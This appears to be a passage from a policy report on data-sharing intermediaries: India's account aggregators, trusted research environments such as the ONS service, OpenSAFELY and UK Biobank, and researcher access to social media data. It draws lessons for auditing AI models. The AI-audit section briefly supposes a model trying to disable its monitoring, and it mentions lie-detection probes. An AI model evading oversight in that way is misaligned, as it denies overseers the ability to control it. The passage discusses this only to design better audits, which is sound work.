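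Official statistics are not an independent check on Sahamati's figures, because the finance ministry credits its numbers to Sahamati. The ministry reported 223 million "users" in September 2025, when Sahamati was counting linked accounts. The ministry probably mistook accounts for people, in which case a person with three linked accounts would count three times.

Growth in consents may also have slowed. Customers completed 7.7 million in April 2024 and 21 million in July 2025, but the monthly figure stayed close to 20 million for the rest of that year. The total announced in September 2026 does not suggest a faster pace since.

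Many requests never produce data. Sahamati's impact report put the fulfilment rate at 65–70%, up from 35–40%, with a target of over 90%. The counters on Sahamati's website in mid-2026 look much worse, with 1,970 million consents "raised" and 493 million (25%) fulfilled.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The system's lifetime average cannot be lower than the rate in its worst period, so either the early rate was far below 35% or the figures measure different things. The website may, for instance, include requests that customers ignored or that lenders sent twice. Sahamati does not define "raised" or "fulfilled" beside the counters, and no outside body has supplied a failure rate that would explain the difference.

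There is better evidence that failed requests deterred lenders. The impact report, from an industry body with little reason to invent the problem, acknowledges that some lenders had joined and then stopped using the system because so few requests succeeded. It adds that they were returning as the success rate improved.

A few companies account for most of the activity. In the six months to September 2025, 20 lenders generated 86.6% of the fulfilled consents for lending, and five of them generated 62.9%. Both shares had fallen over the previous year. Finance companies without banking licences accounted for nearly 93% of lending use. Banks made fewer but larger loans, and by the second half of the financial year they accounted for 47.3% of the value lent.

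The rules cover bank accounts, insurance policies, pensions and tax returns, but almost all the sharing concerns bank accounts. They made up 97.6% of the accounts that customers linked. Insurance policies made up 0.01%, and the shares for pensions and tax returns rounded to zero.

Lenders also told Sahamati why they still bypassed the system. Car dealers and loan agents often control the documents and prefer them on paper. For small loans, a credit bureau's report may be enough. Some customers have several mobile numbers, which makes their main account hard to find. One technology supplier gave an indicative estimate that 47% of bank statements in retail lending arrived as PDFs or scans, 37% through aggregators and 16% through online banking logins.

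### Do customers understand what they approve?

CGAP and Sahamati surveyed 1,860 smartphone users in late 2024. Of those who had applied for a loan in the previous 18 months, 21% recalled sharing data through an aggregator, up from 10% a year earlier. Among people who had not encountered the system while applying for a loan, 30% had heard of it. Awareness was 35% among people with at least an upper secondary education and 18% among the rest, and the gap between men and women had widened from three percentage points to ten.

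Of the people who had used the system to share data for a loan, 85% called the experience good or very good. The main reasons for refusing included not understanding the process and not knowing anyone who had tried it. The survey is only partly independent because Sahamati helped run it.

The survey also measured satisfaction and willingness, not understanding. A customer can be happy with a quick loan without knowing that the lender may continue to check her balance. A better test would ask people, a week after they approved a request, which company could see their account and until when.

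Such checks are common. Sahamati counted over 6 billion deliveries of data against 500 million fulfilled consents, or about 12 deliveries per consent. In its survey, 12 of 16 lenders used the system to monitor borrowers after paying out the loan, and seven used it for debt collection. Customers may have agreed to all of this, and the artefact should record that they did. But approving a dozen readings of an account over many months is a bigger decision than sending one statement, and the approval screen may look much the same for both.

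In December 2025, Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, publicly complained that customers mostly skip the fine print and often agree to terms they have not understood, according to NewsDrum's *SBI MD flags concerns on Account Aggregator's single consent mechanism*. He also objected that one consent covered all kinds of financial product.

Tewari offered an opinion without data, and a big bank has its own reasons to dislike a system that lets rival lenders see its customers' accounts. But Sahamati did not contest the point. Two days later, its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025) welcomed the remarks and promised to discuss "additional guardrails" with its members.

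It is also unclear how freely borrowers consent. In CGAP's survey, a fifth of the people who had shared bank statements for a loan said the lender required it. Lenders asked for statements long before aggregators existed, so the system did not create this pressure. A consent artefact helps a borrower who needs the money mainly by limiting what data the lender gets and for how long, and does much less to make refusal a real option.

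### Britain and the United States

Britain made its banks share data without creating a separate class of consent brokers. The Competition and Markets Authority had found too little competition in retail banking, so in 2017 it ordered the nine largest current-account providers to open common interfaces and fund a body to write the standards. The first interfaces opened in January 2018, though several of the banks missed the deadline.

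A British customer gives permission to an app authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority. The app sends the customer to their own bank to log in and confirm, and the bank then sends the data directly to the app. The bank therefore confirms the permission with the customer and does not have to rely on an intermediary. The drawback is that permissions are scattered across apps and banks, whereas an Indian customer can review those given through an aggregator in one place. The British system was also slow to gain users, even though banks were required to share data, and took about two years to reach its first million.

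In the United States, companies built a large trade in bank data, often by screen scraping, before regulators set any rules. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but it needed detailed regulations to take effect, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued them only in October 2024. The rule would have required banks to share a customer's data with companies the customer had authorised, and forbidden banks to charge those companies for access. Banks sued at once. The Bureau, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court stopped it from enforcing the 2024 version in the meantime.

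The rewrite was still unfinished in August 2026. Berry reported in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026) that the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal. The Bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Later that month, Berry reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) that experts expected another lawsuit whatever the Bureau decided, either from banks if the permitted fees were too low or from financial technology companies if they were too high.

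The dispute shows why fees matter, because a bank that must share data but may set its own fee can still keep out a competitor by charging more than the data are worth to that competitor. India's rules require aggregators to publish their pricing policies, but the Indian system's success has also depended on providers answering requests whether or not they welcome the competition.

The American market has remained patchy. *Open Banking*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, lists a lack of standardisation and technical and operational barriers among the obstacles to wider use.

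### From bank data to all personal data

India is now extending the idea beyond finance. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 creates consent managers, companies through which people will be able to give, review and withdraw permission to use any kind of personal data. Someone could use one service to see which shops, hospitals and apps have permission to use their data, and cancel any permissions they no longer want.

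India's framework for registering consent managers took effect on 13 November 2026, and the government announced an online portal for applications the next day (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*). An applicant must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least ₹20 million, the same minimum the Reserve Bank sets for aggregators. Rijo contrasts consent managers, which owe their duties to the individual, with the software behind cookie banners on European websites, which serves the website that installs it.

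Consent manager applications go to the Data Protection Board of India, which had nobody to consider them. The government advertised for a chairperson and four members in May, but an official told Hindustan Times that it had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). In *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) asked whether the Board was ready for companies that were already prepared to apply. Individuals cannot act through a consent manager until the relevant provisions start in May 2027, so the government had some time to fill the posts, and the scheme has no performance to assess yet.

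The new consent managers will also overlap with the existing aggregators, because both handle permission to share personal data, including bank account data. Live Law's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) describes them as controlling access to the same data after meeting different qualifications. Aggregators answer to the Reserve Bank, and consent managers answer to the Board. If one set of rules turns out to be easier to satisfy, companies will have a reason to choose it.

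### What made the Indian system grow?

Banks had to be compelled to share data. Few would volunteer to help a competitor assess their customers, and some Indian institutions took data without providing any until the Reserve Bank required them to reciprocate. The number of linked accounts tripled in the following year, but lenders' interest was also growing, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the requirement. Regulation alone was not enough to get data moving, since the public launch came five years after the first rules.

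The usefulness of the data depended on standards, most clearly in the case of tax returns. Of 20 lenders that Sahamati asked, 19 wanted tax data, and the system already offered them. Yet only one of 16 lenders was using them to decide on loans. The standard format left out a business's purchases, so a lender could see what a shop had sold but not what it had spent on stock. The tax network also put requests in a five-minute queue, which is a long wait for someone applying on a phone.

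The system grew where commercial demand was strongest. Finance companies had the most to gain because they had no accounts of their own in which to watch a borrower's income and spending, and they became the heaviest users. Of the 19 lenders who rated the system's effect on their ability to judge borrowers, 17 reported at least a moderate improvement. These lenders had chosen to use the system, and Sahamati published no repayment records to support their opinion, but their continued use suggests that they find the data worth having. Customers who shared their statements mostly did so to get a bigger loan or a lower interest rate.

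India introduced all these conditions together, so its experience doesn't show which of them another country could do without. The American experience suggests that demand alone can create a market, although companies there still fight over price and access. Britain's experience suggests that an order can open up banks' data some time before many customers are interested.

Consent managers will be a harder test of the model. Lenders gain from each permission a borrower grants through an aggregator, so they have a reason to show borrowers the request. Shops and apps gain much less from a service that makes permission easier to withdraw, and someone will still have to pay for it.

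## How do trusted research environments work, and what is their record?

Trusted research environments are secure computing facilities where approved researchers can analyse confidential records but cannot take them away. Staff check the results before researchers can take them out. Keeping the data in one place avoids the problem that arises with an Indian lender, which can copy a customer's bank statements once it has received them, whatever the terms of the consent artefact.

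Many of these facilities follow the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed for its own research laboratory. It began in 2003 with safe people, projects, settings and outputs, and the ONS had added safe data by 2008. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), an operator can assess each of the five risks separately but must consider them together to judge the whole system.

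### One study, from application to published table

Suppose an economist wants to know how much former apprentices in different trades earn. She needs individuals' education and tax records, which no government department will publish. She turns to the Secure Research Service, which had 149 available datasets in July 2026, by the ONS's count.

The ONS has to accept her as a safe person, so she takes its training and applies to become an accredited researcher. She can apply for approval of her project at the same time. According to ONS guidance, staff check that the application is complete and the study feasible, and the Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses the study's ethics. The departments that own the records also have to agree, which can take several weeks or longer. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits the project. Anyone can look it up in the Authority's *Public Registers*,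 which name the researchers, the protected data they use and the facility where they work.

To make the data safer, the ONS removes names and other direct identifiers. The economist will still see one row per person, and an unusual combination of trade, age and district could identify somebody she knows. The ONS therefore also controls the setting, by having her work through a secure desktop connected to computers that the ONS runs. She can read the rows, write code and run statistical software, but she can't download the data.

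Researchers can access some datasets from their office or home if their university has an agreement with the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Other datasets must be used in a safe room. The ONS opens its own rooms from 9am to 4pm on weekdays, and universities host smaller ones called SafePods.

When a researcher has a table to publish, she submits it to the service's Statistical Support team. The Department for Education's *DfE ONS statistical disclosure control policy* requires that the table not reveal confidential information about anyone. The same test applies to results that researchers want to take out to show a colleague or continue working on elsewhere. If the team approves the table, she receives the file and can put it in her paper.

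The Five Safes website describes the controls on people, projects and settings as managerial, and those on data and outputs as statistical. A strong control in one area can make up for a weak one in another. The ONS can show the economist detailed rows because it has trained her, restricts where she works and checks her results before they leave.

### Two tables that expose one person

The easiest leak for an output checker to spot is a figure that describes very few people. Suppose the checker requires at least ten people behind every average, and the economist asks to release two figures about former stonemasonry apprentices in one district:

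| Group | People | Average annual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All former apprentices | 12 | £31,250 |
| Men only | 11 | £29,400 |

Each row passes the rule. But 12 people earning £31,250 on average earn £375,000 in total, and the 11 men among them, earning £29,400 on average, earn £323,400, so the only woman earns £51,600. Anyone who knows that she trained there as a stonemason can work out her salary from the two rows.

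The checker could refuse one of the rows or ask the economist to combine the district with its neighbour. Rounding both averages to the nearest £1,000 would also help. Readers would see £31,000 for all 12 people and £29,000 for the men. The total for all 12 would then be within £6,000 of £372,000, and the men's total within £5,500 of £319,000, so a reader could work out only that the woman earned between £41,500 and £64,500.

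Checkers have a harder job when the two rows come from different projects. If another researcher released the men's average three years earlier, a checker who looks only at the new request will find nothing wrong.

### Sending code to the records

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse patient records without seeing them. Ben Goldacre's group at the University of Oxford, now the Bennett Institute, built it with partners in 2020 to study COVID-19 using records from English GP practices. Removing names from such records gives patients limited protection, because someone who knows roughly when a neighbour gave birth and when she broke her leg might be able to identify her whole medical history.

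To use OpenSAFELY, a researcher writes code that specifies which patients to study and which facts to extract about each. OpenSAFELY's software generates made-up records with the same structure as the real ones, and the researcher uses these to develop the analysis on an ordinary computer. When the code works, the researcher submits it to OpenSAFELY to run on the real records. The code runs inside the data centres of the companies that already store the GP records, so nobody has to send the records anywhere.

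OpenSAFELY records every run in a public log that links it to the code. The researcher can view the resulting tables and charts in a secure area, but not the patients' rows, and trained checkers review anything the researcher wants to release. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* uses the same five headings as the ONS. However, its design depends less on trusting people than a secure desktop does, because a desktop user could photograph the screen or remember a striking case.

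The log also makes inconvenient results harder to hide. If a team runs an analysis in 15 ways and publishes only the version it likes, a reader can find the other 14 in the log.

OpenSAFELY soon showed that the design could work. Its first major study, published in *Nature* in July 2020, used the records of more than 17 million adults to find out which of them were more likely to die of COVID-19. The main drawback is that dummy data lack the oddities of real records. Code that works on made-up patients can fail on a misdated prescription, and the researcher has to diagnose the fault without seeing the row that caused it. Browsing the data for something unexpected is also much harder than on a secure desktop.

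### How long researchers wait

The Secure Research Service is well used. ADR UK, a partnership that funds research on government records, counts over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active, in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025). The ONS had 868 current projects in July 2026, 254 of which had started in the previous 12 months.

In the year to September 2026, applications took an average of 56 working days to win approval, including the time researchers spent answering queries, according to ONS figures. The data took another 33 working days on average to arrive, so researchers waited about four months before they could start. The medians were lower, at 50 and 17 days, because a few projects waited much longer than the rest.

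Output checking has caused delays too. The ONS once told researchers to allow five working days, restarting each time they answered a query from the checkers. In a later bulletin, *Service updates*, the ONS asked for at least ten days and admitted that recent requests had taken closer to 15. Requests had become more numerous and complex, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*, and the ONS replaced three levels of clearance with one. The published waiting times do not cover output checks, so it is hard to tell whether checking has become faster. These figures also omit breaches and rejected outputs, which would be better evidence of whether the checks work.

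The ONS had planned to replace its Secure Research Service. ADR UK's *The future of the ONS Secure Research Service* described a gradual move to a cloud-based Integrated Data Service with more processing power and simpler access. But ONS's *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service* announced that the old service would continue indefinitely and the new one was not accepting new applications.

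The United States offers similar access through its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, more than 30 secure sites, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve banks. Before using Census Bureau data, researchers undergo a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Since 2022, researchers have been able to apply to 16 statistical agencies through one website, which reduces duplicated paperwork, though each agency still decides separately.

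American law also requires that projects using the Census Bureau's confidential data benefit the Bureau's own work. An economist can often meet this condition by showing how a study would improve a survey. A similar rule would be a poor one for AI audits, because a developer could reject an awkward investigation on the grounds that it would not benefit the company.

### From copies to shared facilities

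For years the National Health Service (NHS) had sent copies of patient records to outside organisations after replacing names with codes. The Goldacre Review, which Goldacre and Jessica Morley wrote for the British government in 2022, said that the codes gave too little protection and that nobody could keep track of the copies. It recommended making trusted research environments the norm, building only a few of them, and requiring researchers to share their code. Goldacre had a stake in this approach because his group ran OpenSAFELY.

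The government adopted the policy of keeping NHS data in secure environments later that year, but it has been slower to consolidate those environments. In 2024 another government-commissioned review, by the epidemiologist Cathie Sudlow, found that researchers were still struggling with slow and overlapping approvals. The government and Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, responded in 2025 with plans for a Health Data Research Service that would provide a single point of access. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, complains that the new service has funding for only five years. It also says that Health Data Research UK, the older body at the centre of the field, faces no consequences for its failings.

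### What UK Biobank left out

UK Biobank found that it is hard to get back copies of data that researchers have downloaded. It holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers and, according to the *BMJ* editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, has contributed to more than 18,000 research papers. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it let those it approved download data with names and addresses removed. Their institutions signed contracts to protect the data, use them only for the approved project and delete them afterwards.

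Some researchers accidentally posted UK Biobank data online. Journals often ask authors to publish their code, and authors who uploaded it to GitHub sometimes included the data files. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that a Guardian investigation found one dataset with hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

The *BMJ* editorial says that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, a privacy researcher who posts as Cynddl later counted 110 notices, covering 197 code repositories. Cynddl also co-wrote the editorial, so the two counts are not independent. In reply to the Guardian, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), told participants there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will.

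UK Biobank had already begun moving researchers to a hosted platform, which Wellcome provided £20 million to establish. It opened the platform to all researchers in 2021 because its new genome sequences were too large to download. In mid-2024, UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data and marked its own files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their results, however, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

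On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. In June, an oversight committee reported the findings of the investigation that followed, which UK Biobank (2026) published in full. Three listings offered participants' data, and one advertised records on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible had altered files on its research platform and exported them as results. In two of the cases, the hospitals involved said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

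Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The committee warned that it was relying heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them. Its independent risk expert added that UK Biobank might never have known without the tip-off.

UK Biobank had said throughout that it followed the Five Safes. Its original controls shared their names with those of the Secure Research Service, but some of them did much less:

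| | UK Biobank's original controls | Secure Research Service |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Staff vet researchers | The ONS trains and accredits researchers |
| Safe projects | Health research in the public interest | Ethical research with a public benefit |
| Safe data | No direct identifiers | No direct identifiers |
| Safe settings | A contract tells institutions to keep downloads secure | Researchers work on ONS systems from approved places |
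| Safe outputs | Staff review researchers' publications | Staff check results before they leave |

Reviewing publications will not catch someone who exports half a million records and never publishes. The platform had secured the environment where researchers worked but did not check what they exported, so the leak is stronger evidence against running a secure facility without output checks than against trusted research environments in general.

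The repair has been slow and has disrupted research. UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April, stopping running analyses, and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. It then planned a phased return from September. By late October an outside security firm had approved the platform, but Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control NHS data. A notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) describes the dataset as reopening in stages. Meanwhile, doctoral students had missed or feared missing thesis deadlines.

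The committee estimated that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank is therefore buying an automated system that uses AI to decide which files need a human reviewer. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, said researchers would at first be unable to download any results, and that downloads would then go through a manual check with limited capacity. He hoped to have the automated system by early 2027, but the committee's timetable scheduled the decision software for completion between April and June.

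None of this retrieves the copies that were already downloaded. About 1,200 projects were still entitled to hold copies in April 2026, and about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed deleting theirs. UK Biobank can audit them under the contract, but auditing protects the data much less than never sending copies would have.

Participants seem to have been forgiving so far. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that operators should continue to supervise researchers after approving them, and hold institutions responsible for what happens to the data. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts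 data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance is organised around the Five Safes, so its effect will depend largely on whether anyone tests the controls used to meet them.

### When the output is a trained model

Output checkers know how to check a table of averages, but a trained machine learning model is much harder to check because it may contain traces of its training records, spread across thousands or millions of numbers. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that existing checks were unsuitable for such models.

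Some models sort patients using a series of yes-or-no questions. If one path through the questions leads to a single patient, anyone who has the model can read off part of that patient's record. Other models reveal data less directly. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients at its HIV clinic to predict who will miss an appointment, and its predictions have 99% confidence for patients in the training data but only 80% for others. Someone who knows a man's details could enter them, see the 99%, and infer that he attends the clinic. Researchers call this a membership inference attack.

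Environments could follow the ONS, which lets researchers use machine learning to produce tables, charts, reports or code but forbids them to export or import model files. The export ban protects the records, but it also prevents other scientists from testing the model or reproducing the work.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) offers a less drastic approach, a software package called SACRO-ML. The package runs simulated attacks on a finished model and measures how much they reveal. It can also examine a model's planned settings before training, so that researchers don't spend weeks on a model that a checker is likely to reject.

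*A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) examines models that classify people through a series of questions. It notes that British regulators recognise the risk of attacks on these models but have given general advice instead of practical tools. A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, and the same is true of queries in an AI audit that find no problem.

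UK Biobank's oversight committee wanted an urgent review because it saw a "reasonable prospect" that users could prompt an AI model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data.

Keeping a model inside a secure environment does not settle objections to its purpose. Researchers trained a model called Foresight on the records of 57 million people within NHS England's secure environment, and the records stayed there. NHS England still paused the project in 2025, after doctors' organisations complained that nobody had consulted them about this use of data collected for COVID-19 research. medConfidential also disputes that the model has had any success.

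### How much would carry over to an AI audit?

In an AI audit, the developer's model and training data often need protecting. The results an auditor wants to take out of a secure environment may include transcripts, measurements of activations or a probe trained to detect lies. Even a simple probe reveals the width of the hidden layer it reads, because it has one weight for each value in that layer.

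The usual rules for tables would also hide important audit findings. Output checkers suppress small numbers because a count of one may describe an identifiable person. But if a model tried to disable its monitoring once in 10,000 tests, that one case may be the most important finding of the audit. Checkers would need rules about which technical details a transcript may reveal, and would have to allow auditors to report rare and embarrassing events.

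The rules on what users can bring in would also need to change. The Secure Research Service bans imported models, but the most successful tool in the contest run by Sheshadri and colleagues used a second model to write text for the target model to continue. An environment for AI audits would have to accept such tools and check that they could not leak anything.

OpenSAFELY's design looks the more promising of the two. An auditor could develop tests on an openly available model, as researchers do with dummy data, and then send the code to run on the developer's model. This would suit fixed tests, such as measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests. An open-ended search for hidden behaviour, where the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers, would probably require something closer to a secure desktop.

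A log of every run would also be valuable, because neither side could quietly drop a test that went badly. Publishing it immediately would show the developer the auditor's tests, so the intermediary could keep it private during the audit and release it later, perhaps without the tests the auditor plans to reuse.

Staffing may be less of a problem for AI audits than UK Biobank's estimate suggests. The 80 checkers in that estimate would have served tens of thousands of researchers, whereas only a handful of organisations currently audit leading AI models. Each audit output would be harder to assess, but there would be far fewer of them.

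Delay is a more serious problem. The average project at the Secure Research Service waits more than four times as long for its data as the 20 business days the EU code sets for an evaluation. By then the developer might have released the model and moved on to the next. An intermediary would have to accredit auditors and agree standard terms in advance, so that a new model required only a short check.

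The hardest feature of trusted research environments to reproduce in AI audits is an operator with no stake in the results. The ONS loses nothing if a study finds that former stonemasons are badly paid. In its system, the closest equivalent to an AI developer is the department that owns the records. Researchers need that department's approval, and it may dislike a study that makes its policies look bad. This veto may do little harm when most research doesn't threaten the department, but in an AI audit it would let a developer refuse or delay the investigation most likely to find something wrong.

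## What happened when researchers sought social media companies' data through intermediaries?

Researchers who seek data from Facebook or TikTok are usually investigating whether the company is doing harm, so the company under investigation holds the evidence, as in an AI audit. Since 2018 researchers have tried both negotiating for access and using the law to compel it.

### Social Science One

In April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, Facebook agreed to share data through a new intermediary called Social Science One. Its founders, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, designed it so that a commission of senior academics would sign non-disclosure agreements, learn what data Facebook had and help decide what to release. In exchange for this access, the commission's members gave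 up the right to publish research based on what they saw. Other academics could apply for the released data and publish without Facebook's approval, and charitable foundations would fund their work. Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* describes the approach as "mutually incentive-compatible", meaning that each side should gain by keeping to it.

The bargain prevented Facebook from vetoing a paper, but it gave Social Science One no way to make Facebook deliver the data. More than a year and a half later, researchers had only a "light" version of the promised dataset of web links shared on Facebook. In a statement that the Social Science Research Council republished, Social Science One called this version extremely limited in scientific value and complained that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access". Some researchers had also received access to CrowdTangle,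 a Facebook tool for following posts on public pages, which also had limitations.

The full dataset arrived in February 2020, 22 months after the announcement. King and Persily called it one of the largest social science datasets ever constructed, with more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. For each link, researchers could see the country where people had shared it, whether fact-checkers had examined it, and the total views, shares and likes from different kinds of people. A later release covered about 57 million links.

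Facebook had deliberately made the totals inaccurate to protect its users. It used a form of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person's data went in. In its basic form, the technique requires that

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S],

where M is the procedure that produces the published figures, D and D′ are two versions of the data that differ by one person, and S is any set of possible results. When ε is small, the results are almost equally likely with or without that person.

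The noise matters much more for small counts than for large ones. Suppose it typically shifts each count by about 2,000 views. A link that 300 women in their twenties saw might appear with 2,300 views, or minus 1,700. But if the noise on each count is independent, averaging over n links reduces it to about 2,000/√n, or 20 views for 10,000 links. Researchers could therefore study broad patterns but not obscure links or small groups.

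The noise protected the people who had clicked on the links. Some critics thought it pointless because the dataset listed the links openly, but that objection overlooks those people. The complaint that only Facebook could see the exact figures is harder to answer, because outsiders had few ways to notice a mistake.

### Half the American users were missing

Facebook mistakenly left out of the American data everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its users in the United States, and announced this on 10 September 2021. The researchers had wanted to study how misinformation spread among Americans in general, but had received data only on the more politically engaged half. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that they had been using the data in numerous studies for two years.

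Feinberg reported in The Independent that an outsider, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, found the problem. He noticed that the dataset did not match a report on popular content that Facebook had published the month before. Social Science One had reviewed proposals and negotiated privacy protections, but evidently nobody had compared the released totals with Facebook's raw records.

Allen and colleagues (2021) described how the error affected their own work in an addendum to a research note. The note, published only weeks earlier, had examined a different distortion. The dataset included only links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times, which made news in general, and fake news in particular, look up to four times as common as it was. After the announcement, the team accepted Facebook's invitation to redo the analysis on corrected data, and Facebook's staff did the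 same. Their results matched, which is reassuring for that note, but the team depended on the company it was studying for both the correction and early access to it.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) tried a closer collaboration for the 2020 US presidential election. Its researchers worked with outside academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw user data, while the academics had the final say over the papers' content. The academics took no money from the company, which Tucker told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) was "crucial to our independence".

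The collaboration allowed experiments that no outsider could have run. With users' consent, the team showed some people the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed, removed reshared posts from other people's feeds, and showed a third group less from sources that shared their politics. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, about two years late. The lead researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that sorting and analysing the data had taken much longer than they expected, and the Capitol riot of January 2021 had also extended the project.

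None of the three changes significantly reduced political polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented this as further evidence that the platforms' key features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, the academics who produced the studies disagreed with this interpretation. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* notes that the experiments made subtle adjustments over three months. They could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, or what effect years of the ordinary feed had already had.

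Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's rapporteur. He observed the work throughout and published his assessment in *Science* alongside the papers. In Tech Policy Press' interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said the research was rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but he did not think the project should be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

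Wagner's criticism was mostly about who set the agenda. The University of Wisconsin–Madison quotes him as writing that Meta had shaped the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' overall independence. For example, Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner suggests one could read this as an attempt to make the lack of large effects the headline, which would weaken the case for new regulation. The evidence does not establish Meta's motive.

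Meta insists in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. The academics partly agreed. Several of them, and Wagner, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the research. They also defended the project's value in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), but warned that future collaborations should not depend on permission.

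These accounts are compatible. Meta could answer every request honestly and still influence the research through the order of the papers or what outsiders knew to request. For example, Meta introduced emergency measures around the election. If they made the ordinary feed cleaner than usual, the experiments compared their altered feeds with an unusual baseline. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta’s Break Glass Measures* says that the public still knows little about these measures, and that Meta arranged no similar partnership for the 2024 election.

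Companies have also withdrawn simpler kinds of access. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that Twitter, now X, ended its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. Meta replaced it with the Content Library, a portal through which approved researchers search public posts. A university data archive initially reviewed the applications, so Meta did not choose the researchers, but it did decide what the portal contained.

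### A legal right to ask

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 was meant to remove the need for permission. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Article 40 requires these companies to give "vetted researchers" access to data that the public cannot see.

Suppose a psychologist in Leiden wants to know how often TikTok recommends videos about extreme dieting to teenagers. She has to meet seven conditions, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces from the Act:

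- She belongs to a research organisation.
- She is independent of commercial interests.
- She discloses who funds the research.
- She can keep the data secure and protect personal information.
- The data and the time she asks for are necessary and proportionate.
- The research concerns "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections, or companies' efforts to reduce them.
- She will publish the results free of charge.

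Researchers don't have to live in the EU to use this route, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains, but charities and journalists not affiliated with a research organisation cannot use it. A separate provision, Article 40(12), lets academics and non-profit bodies apply directly to the company for data that are already public.

The psychologist may not know what TikTok records about its recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets detailed rules for Article 40, therefore requires companies to publish catalogues of their data. She can also request data that the catalogue omits, such as the results of tests on new features.

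She applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch regulator, which makes an initial assessment, or directly to the regulator in Ireland, where TikTok has its European base. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, encourages EU researchers to apply through the regulator in their own country because it expects so many applications. Either way, the Irish regulator makes the final decision. If it approves, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request", which states what data TikTok must provide, by when and how. Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission, the company then has a legal duty to provide access.

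The regulator also decides whether the psychologist receives the data or must work in a secure environment run by TikTok or a third party. The operator of that environment has to give each researcher an individual account, log their activity, guard against copying and supply enough computing power for the project. The rules do not expressly require anyone to check results before they leave the environment, a control that UK Biobank's platform lacked. TikTok cannot add its own restrictions on storage or standard analytical tools.

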